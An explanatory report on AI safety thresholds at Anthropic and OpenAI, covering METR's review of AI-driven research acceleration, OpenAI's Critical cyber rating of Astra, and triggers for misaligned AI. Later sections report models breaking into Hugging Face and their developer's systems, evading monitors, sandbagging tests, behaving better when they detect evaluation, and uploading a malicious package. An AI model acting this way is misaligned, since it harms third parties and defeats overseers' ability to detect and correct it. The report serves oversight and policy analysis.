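The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Compared with the slower years before it, the rate of progress would have nearly doubled, but a new training method seems to explain this better than automated research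 does. The July definition guards against wrongly attributing such a speedup to automated research because it uses the fastest earlier rate as the baseline and takes the cause into account.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, but found the possibility hard to rule out. In its risk report that month, Anthropic called the chance of a catastrophe from automated research very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff.

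METR (2026) published its review in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research in key fields.

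Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, according to The Next Web. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its best tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register improvement.

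Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

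Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published two reports on 5 November, one estimating the acceleration and the other reviewing the August argument. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

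A threshold that covers expected progress can trigger a response before the acceleration happens, which is useful if safeguards take months to build. But it let Anthropic declare the threshold met in November without saying whether its August finding had been wrong.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

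Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. These dates matter because a model can speed up research inside the company long before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which is based on a method from exam design. The method estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so analysts can compare models tested on different tasks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another set of notes on Anthropic's methods, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To calculate the acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later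 slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

METR's estimate was 1.9 for the year since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough spread of plausible values gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

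The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the second is right, Anthropic's own trend is the better guide to its progress.

METR also considered evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

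METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. With AI, the researcher said, they tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

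Even the 80% figure is open to interpretation. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. A strict reader might count only AI's contribution, which would bring the pace to 1.8 times the old one, and conclude that AI has not doubled it. But under the policy, the acceleration need only be plausibly due to automation, so a more natural reading would count the whole increase. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

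### What the redactions hid

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

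The missing evidence matters most for judging what caused the acceleration. Readers can see how METR arrived at 1.9 and how much the figure changes under other assumptions, but not why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted those reasons, as Cotra notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

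Seeing the redacted evidence would not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. But other experts might have weighed the evidence differently, and METR acknowledged that without it, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. This is a difficulty with a threshold for AI research, because good evidence that a company has sped up may also reveal how it did so. If rivals copied the methods, publication could worsen the race that the threshold is meant to give warning of.

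Companies have withheld much less from METR on other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Evidence of weak monitoring can embarrass a company, but it's less useful to a competitor trying to build better models.

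Anthropic's terms with METR have varied too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was a lighter review of another part of the August report. The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Anthropic made no redactions.

A developer could let several independent teams examine the same confidential evidence and publish their conclusions separately. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they would learn whether qualified people disagreed about it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the full report without showing it to competitors.

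### Low risk, but perhaps over the threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the AI research threshold, which it called an early warning threshold. The usual case for capability thresholds assumes the opposite pattern, that people can agree more easily on what a model can do than on how much harm it will cause.

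The two conclusions are compatible. Anthropic set this threshold to warn of a danger before it became serious, so its models could cross it while the risk was still low. But together the conclusions show that neither can substitute for the other.

METR and Anthropic probably found it easier to agree about risk because "low" covers a wide range. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, another puts it at 0.5%, and both would call anything under 1% low. Their estimates differ by a factor of 50, but they give the same answer. METR's plausible figures for the pace of research, 1.3 and 3, differ by little more than a factor of two, but 1.3 is below the threshold and 3 is above it. Whether outsiders can verify a finding therefore depends heavily on how close the estimate is to the threshold.

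METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk is "low" is also weak evidence that the estimate is sound. Anthropic gives no number for "low", and METR based its review largely on information that Anthropic supplied. If that information omitted an important danger, both could have missed it.

METR's May conclusion about Opus 4.6 also depended mainly on the model's inability to do the research. A company whose models can do the research will need to show something else, such as that its safeguards work or that it can manage faster development.

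The AI research threshold is also an unusual capability threshold. A virology test measures how well a model answers a fixed set of questions, but to establish that AI has doubled the pace of research, an assessor has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without it. This resembles a risk estimate because it depends on something nobody can observe. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is good evidence that thresholds of this kind are hard to verify, but much weaker evidence about simple test results.

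Because Anthropic's August finding placed its models below the threshold, heavy redactions could not make an outside review compulsory. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could still have requested one but had not, according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* urged the trust to request one next time. METR did examine the section, but under a separate, voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

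### What an outsider can check

If a developer reports that a model solved half of 100 tasks, an outsider with the model and the tasks can run them again. If the true rate is 70%, the new score will probably fall between about 60% and 80%, which is enough to show that the reported 50% was wrong. The outsider also needs to use the same tools and computing budget, because a change in either may change the score.

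Limited access is often the main obstacle to outside verification. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it through Anthropic's servers. METR used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It did not intend the tests to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policy.

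Outsiders might have missed the acceleration even if they had spent more time with the released models and correctly verified every published score. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Scores from newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

An outsider can check elicitation by reading the developer's prompts and logs, then testing the model with better tools or a larger budget. Repeating the developer's test isn't enough. If the new test produces a much higher score, the developer's test was too weak. If it doesn't, the result can raise confidence in the developer's score, but someone more skilled might still get a higher one, so it can't prove that the model has no hidden ability.

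An estimate of probability or impact is harder to verify, but outsiders can still find errors in it. They can check the arithmetic, ask where each input came from, and see how much the answer changes when they replace a doubtful assumption. METR, for example, found the miscounted survey answer.

Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Suppose that effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold a year, through a 3-fold increase in training computation and a 3-fold gain from better methods. Doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). If training computation still grows only 3-fold, better methods must provide a 27-fold gain, which is three years of ordinary improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3).

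Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so faster work by itself produces less than proportionate progress. In the simple model that Cotra uses:

pace of improvement in methods = (experiment compute)^½ × (research labour)^½

If experiment compute grows only at its old rate, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive to triple the pace. Cotra puts the increase at 4 to 9 times at this step, then raises it to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

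A reader can change the exponents to see how they affect the necessary productivity gain. If labour matters twice as much as compute, its exponent is ⅔ and the gain falls from 9 to about 5. If labour matters half as much, its exponent is ⅓ and the gain rises to 27. The calculation doesn't establish which exponents are right, but it shows that better evidence about them would help.

Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity gain of about 12 times in informal emoji polls on Slack. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. People may misjudge their own productivity, and an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for chips.

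Some inputs to a catastrophe estimate, such as the number of would-be attackers, are even harder to audit. Auditors can check that a developer has stated its assumptions honestly and considered other values, but not that the assumptions are correct.

Another way to assess forecasters is to compare their predictions with what happens. This works well for weather forecasts, because it rains often, but hardly works for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the two figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by a ratio of 0.997 to 0.985, or about 1.012 to 1. It would take nearly 250 such years for the evidence to favour that estimate by 20 to 1, and the technology would have changed completely long before then.

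Forecasters can instead make predictions about near-term events, such as the result of a laboratory trial or the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is much higher, though its range includes 1.3. A record of such predictions can show who understands AI development, but good forecasters of AI progress may be poor judges of how often people attempt terrorism.

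Outsiders can still check capability results more easily than catastrophe estimates when they can use the model and the test has room for higher scores, but this advantage is shrinking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

If a model fails too few of the tasks in a test, the test can't place an upper limit on the model's ability. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but they also need to know how long people take to do them. METR has hired programmers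 to find out, but timing a task that takes several weeks occupies each programmer for that long.

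## OpenAI's cyber threshold

Hacking ability is easier to test than the pace of research, because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds for this ability, and at the higher one the company must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached the higher threshold, and it released the model four weeks later.

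### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each subject it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws that matter in real attacks).

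A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-day flaws (those the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity level and develop working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, when told only what to achieve, it can work out a new way to attack a well-protected target and carry out the whole attack itself.

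The two levels require safeguards at different times:

| Safeguard | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Security around the model | During development | During development |
| Protection against misuse | Before outside release | During development |
| Protection against harmful actions by the model itself | Before large-scale use inside OpenAI | During development |

The framework gives examples of safeguards that would be enough for High but none for Critical. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical, it must "halt further development". The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

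The first version of the framework, from December 2023, used the term "risk levels" but defined them mainly by what a model could do. OpenAI planned to report each model's risk before and after safeguards. It assessed the effect of safeguards by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses the test questions scores low, but someone with a jailbreak might still be able to use the capability.

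The 2025 version calls the levels capability thresholds and assesses safeguards separately. Astra's "critical" label therefore describes what the model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI released it after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The old usage persists in the press. For example, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

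The framework requires OpenAI's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses decides. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

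### Safeguards before proof

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as High before it has proof that the model has reached that threshold. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the threshold for biology. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High for biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but turned on the safeguards as a precaution.

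In December 2025, OpenAI extended its precautionary practice to cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes the company as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cybersecurity capability. One OpenAI model had scored 27% on a hacking exercise that August, and another scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

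This means staff have to rule the danger out before they can leave the safeguards off. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the same default, but OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and the advisory group may recommend no further action if the model's automated test scores are low enough.

Treating a model as High as a precaution makes late safeguards less likely, but outsiders can't tell from the label whether the model has the ability or OpenAI couldn't rule it out.

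### From "cannot rule out" to release

Before OpenAI warned about Astra, another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which halted some of Astra's training.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until suitable safeguards were in place.

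Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. Automated detectors now checked the model's internal activity at every token and passed suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

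OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and developed working exploits for both.

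Outside tests suggest that the boundary between High and Critical is less clear than the labels imply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, could already find and exploit serious zero-day flaws in several real systems. Whether a model has reached Critical therefore depends heavily on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

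OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work, and OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders.

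In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still try again after a refusal, as with xAI's limit on answers, but a long attack may require the model to comply many times without setting off the monitors.

OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might launch an attack without being asked. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors during sabotage tasks when testers asked it to. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, which weakens any trigger that relies on test scores.

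### A hardened network with nobody watching

Independent evidence of a full attack came three months after the release. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported how OpenAI's models had performed on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute had left a way in for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

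Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help or internet access, and the institute tested them with their cyber safeguards off. A configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login details. The test therefore shows more about what a model can do once it has some internal access than about whether it can break in from outside.

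The institute considers the results a minimum, because the models might perform better with better tools or prompts. It also thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, since the models planned and carried out new attacks on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 74% on this network (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). But all 12 runs used one fairly small network without cloud systems or real users, so the rate elsewhere could be very different.

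The network had automated defences, but no security team to notice an attack and respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage. In the earlier formula for expected harm (N × P × h), the institute measured P, the chance of success, under conditions that favour the attacker. It did not measure N, the number of attempts, or h, the harm from each success.

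If a security team had a 10% chance of stopping an attack in each hour it lasted, and the models behaved as they did in the test, a 15.4-hour attack would succeed about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4) and a 42.6-hour attack only about 1% of the time. At the median costs, each success would cost roughly $850 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $38,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models have perfect records on the test and the same Critical rating, but in this example a successful attack costs about 45 times as much with the older one.

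The lack of defenders doesn't mean the real risk is low. A 20% success rate would be alarming if criminals had the resources to attack thousands of companies, and organisations with nobody watching their networks would be even less protected. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

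### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

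These conditions are stricter than a general permission to match competitors, but for most of them, OpenAI itself decides whether it has complied. The condition that its safeguards remain "more protective" is also easy to meet. If a rival's safeguards stopped 50% of misuse, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 95% to stopping 51% and still meet this condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent such a large reduction.

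The clause also treats models above the same threshold as comparable. If a rival released a model like GPT-6 Astra with weak safeguards, OpenAI might argue that weakening the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra would add little risk. But attackers would have good reason to switch to GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed the same test in about a third of the time and at less than half the cost.

OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. However, its advisory group also considers rivals' models and safeguards whenever it assesses whether OpenAI's own safeguards are good enough, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this specially. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

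### In time for the release, late for development

The cyber threshold prompted action before Astra's release. OpenAI gave notice 27 days ahead and used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards and limit access to its most dangerous abilities.

The trigger for extra safeguards during development came late. The framework requires them once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol's zero-day discoveries were a warning that the next model might. Yet OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use only when it had test results it couldn't dismiss. It had also failed to update the framework in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

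The threshold also did not trigger the two-week training pause, which followed the Hugging Face incident. The model involved in that incident was not rated Critical, so a rule that reserved the strictest development controls for Critical models would not have covered it.

OpenAI then added substantial safeguards, but it didn't halt all development. It continued smaller training runs while it tightened security, and resumed the largest one before formally designating Astra as Critical. This may have been reasonable, because the company needed to test its new controls. But its announcements don't give a general standard that outsiders could apply to the next Critical model, so OpenAI decided both what safeguards to use and whether they were good enough.

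Still, OpenAI did say that a model had reached a threshold with a severe consequence attached. This is some evidence against the worry that companies will always find a reason to say their models are below such thresholds. The evidence is limited because OpenAI interpreted the halt as a partial slowdown, and because a public security incident had already made caution easier to justify.

### What a risk limit would have changed

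A risk limit could have led to a stricter or a more lenient decision, depending on which effects counted. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion in damage a year, far above their $1 billion limit. To meet that limit, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards cut attackers' effective access by about 98.5%, and a 91.5% refusal rate in tests doesn't show this.

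But the estimate assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If yearly damage starts at $500 billion and AI adds $67.9 billion, defenders would need to prevent about 12% of the new total to cancel out the increase. Nobody has shown that they would, but that isn't an absurd amount for defenders using models that can find flaws across many systems. A limit on net damage might therefore have allowed the release even with fairly leaky safeguards.

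OpenAI's definition of severe harm complicates the comparison. An extra $67.9 billion in damage from many separate crimes is below the "hundreds of billions" of dollars in that definition, so the framework might not treat it as severe. A limit on total added damage would cover those crimes, but OpenAI's thresholds target catastrophes.

The benefits to defenders also depend on who gets access and when. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced frequent refusals from the leading models. Three days after the August notice, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. With Astra, it again reserved the most advanced uses for selected testers. A good risk estimate would favour an access programme because it can distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal gang, which a capability threshold doesn't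 do.

A risk estimate could also help OpenAI decide how long defenders should have a model before others get it. A model can find a flaw quickly, but organisations may take months to install the fix. If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each week, about 66% would still be open after four weeks and 6% after six months. OpenAI's framework provides for gradual access but gives no way to choose between a four-week and a six-month head start.

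## Triggers for misaligned AI systems

The thresholds for biological weapons and hacking mostly concern people who misuse a model, but a model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The divergence can be mundane, such as advice to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, which would leave the car at home. In the most serious cases, a model would secretly pursue a goal of its own, for example by sabotaging safety research its developer had assigned it.

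### What a capability test leaves out

Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm also applies to misalignment, except that the model itself makes the attempts. The number of attempts depends on how often the model runs and on its propensity, which is how likely it is to behave in a certain way, not whether it can. The harm depends largely on the model's access. A model that edits the code used to train its successor can do far more damage than one that only answers questions. Capability tests don't measure propensity or access.

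Testing for a rare propensity is difficult even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. Suppose a company runs a model a million times a day, and the model attempts sabotage in one run out of ten million. The company would face an attempt about every ten days, but there would be only a 0.1% chance of seeing one in a test of 10,000 runs.

Many safeguards against misuse take effect just before release, which may be too late for misalignment because developers use new models internally first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during this internal use. For example, a model might start running without permission inside the company or corrupt its successor. The paper adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

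Internal use is already extensive. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model to write software and generate training data for AI. The Hugging Face break-in also began inside a company, and nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

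A misaligned model might also do badly in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can miss an ability because their tests are too weak, but a sandbagging model would be withholding it. Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of a group of tasks, and a model can solve 80%. If it deliberately fails four in ten of the tasks it could solve, it scores 48% and stays below the threshold. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra could underperform without being detected.

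### How often models recognise tests

A model that sandbags only on tests has to distinguish them from real work. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's recent models increasingly treat its behavioural audits as tests. Treating the audit as a test affected the model's choices in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

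Anthropic gets these figures by having an investigator examine each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice, so the figures exclude cases where a model recognised a test but did nothing differently. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing is real.

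An informal experiment suggests the first effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs began the prompt with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A developer who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating in unlabelled runs about fivefold.

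The finding is very tentative, as peralice stresses, because it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate programming task with exploitable flaws, so it may have learned to recognise certain kinds of test without becoming more honest elsewhere.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this evidence more obvious, the model still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Its stated belief that it was in a test is therefore weak evidence about why it acted.

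### Capability alone

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set two capability thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to plan towards a goal in ways that could involve evading human control. A model reached the lower threshold if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model reached the higher threshold if it might do so even when the company automatically monitored its written reasoning.

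An important advantage of this design is that nobody has to show that a model has bad intentions. The company must act if it can't rule out the ability. But the company chooses the tests and decides what "significantly" means. A misaligned model could also fail the tests deliberately, and a model that is better at evading oversight would do so more convincingly, so the trigger is least reliable for the models it is most meant to catch. The trigger also leaves out access, so a model that is bad at hiding its actions but has wide permissions could do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

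Anthropic's old threshold for models that could replace a junior AI researcher was a less direct capability trigger. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. As it became hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is easier than deciding whether one could replace a researcher, but the result still depends on whether the newer model performs to its full ability.

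### Reliance, access and capability together

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a separate threshold for misalignment. People must rely heavily on the AI systems, the systems must have extensive access to sensitive assets, and they must have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold doesn't require evidence that the systems are inclined to carry out such sabotage.

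Once systems meet these conditions, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen. At first, the argument may rest mainly on what the systems can't do. Later it will probably need restrictions on access and evidence that the systems aren't inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may become able to "detect and manipulate testing".

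Two of the three conditions, reliance and access, depend on how the company uses the model, so the model can't avoid them by failing a test. An auditor could check which systems the model can change and how much of its work staff review. The developer can also reduce the danger by removing permissions, without retraining the model.

But a developer could interpret "highly relied on" or "extensive access" narrowly. For example, it might divide sensitive permissions among ten agents and assess each separately, even if the agents can work together. The policy refers to "systems" in the plural, so the sensible interpretation is that the agents should be assessed together. The policy also requires an analysis of any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones, but the 30-day deadline starts only when the company concludes that a model poses such risks.

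The threshold covers only sabotage that could contribute to a global catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's systems might not meet it, even though the victim would have good reason to want safeguards. Under the policy, the threshold is expected to apply eventually to AI in governments and other high-stakes settings, where the developer may know much less about what a model can access.

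### A limit on dishonesty

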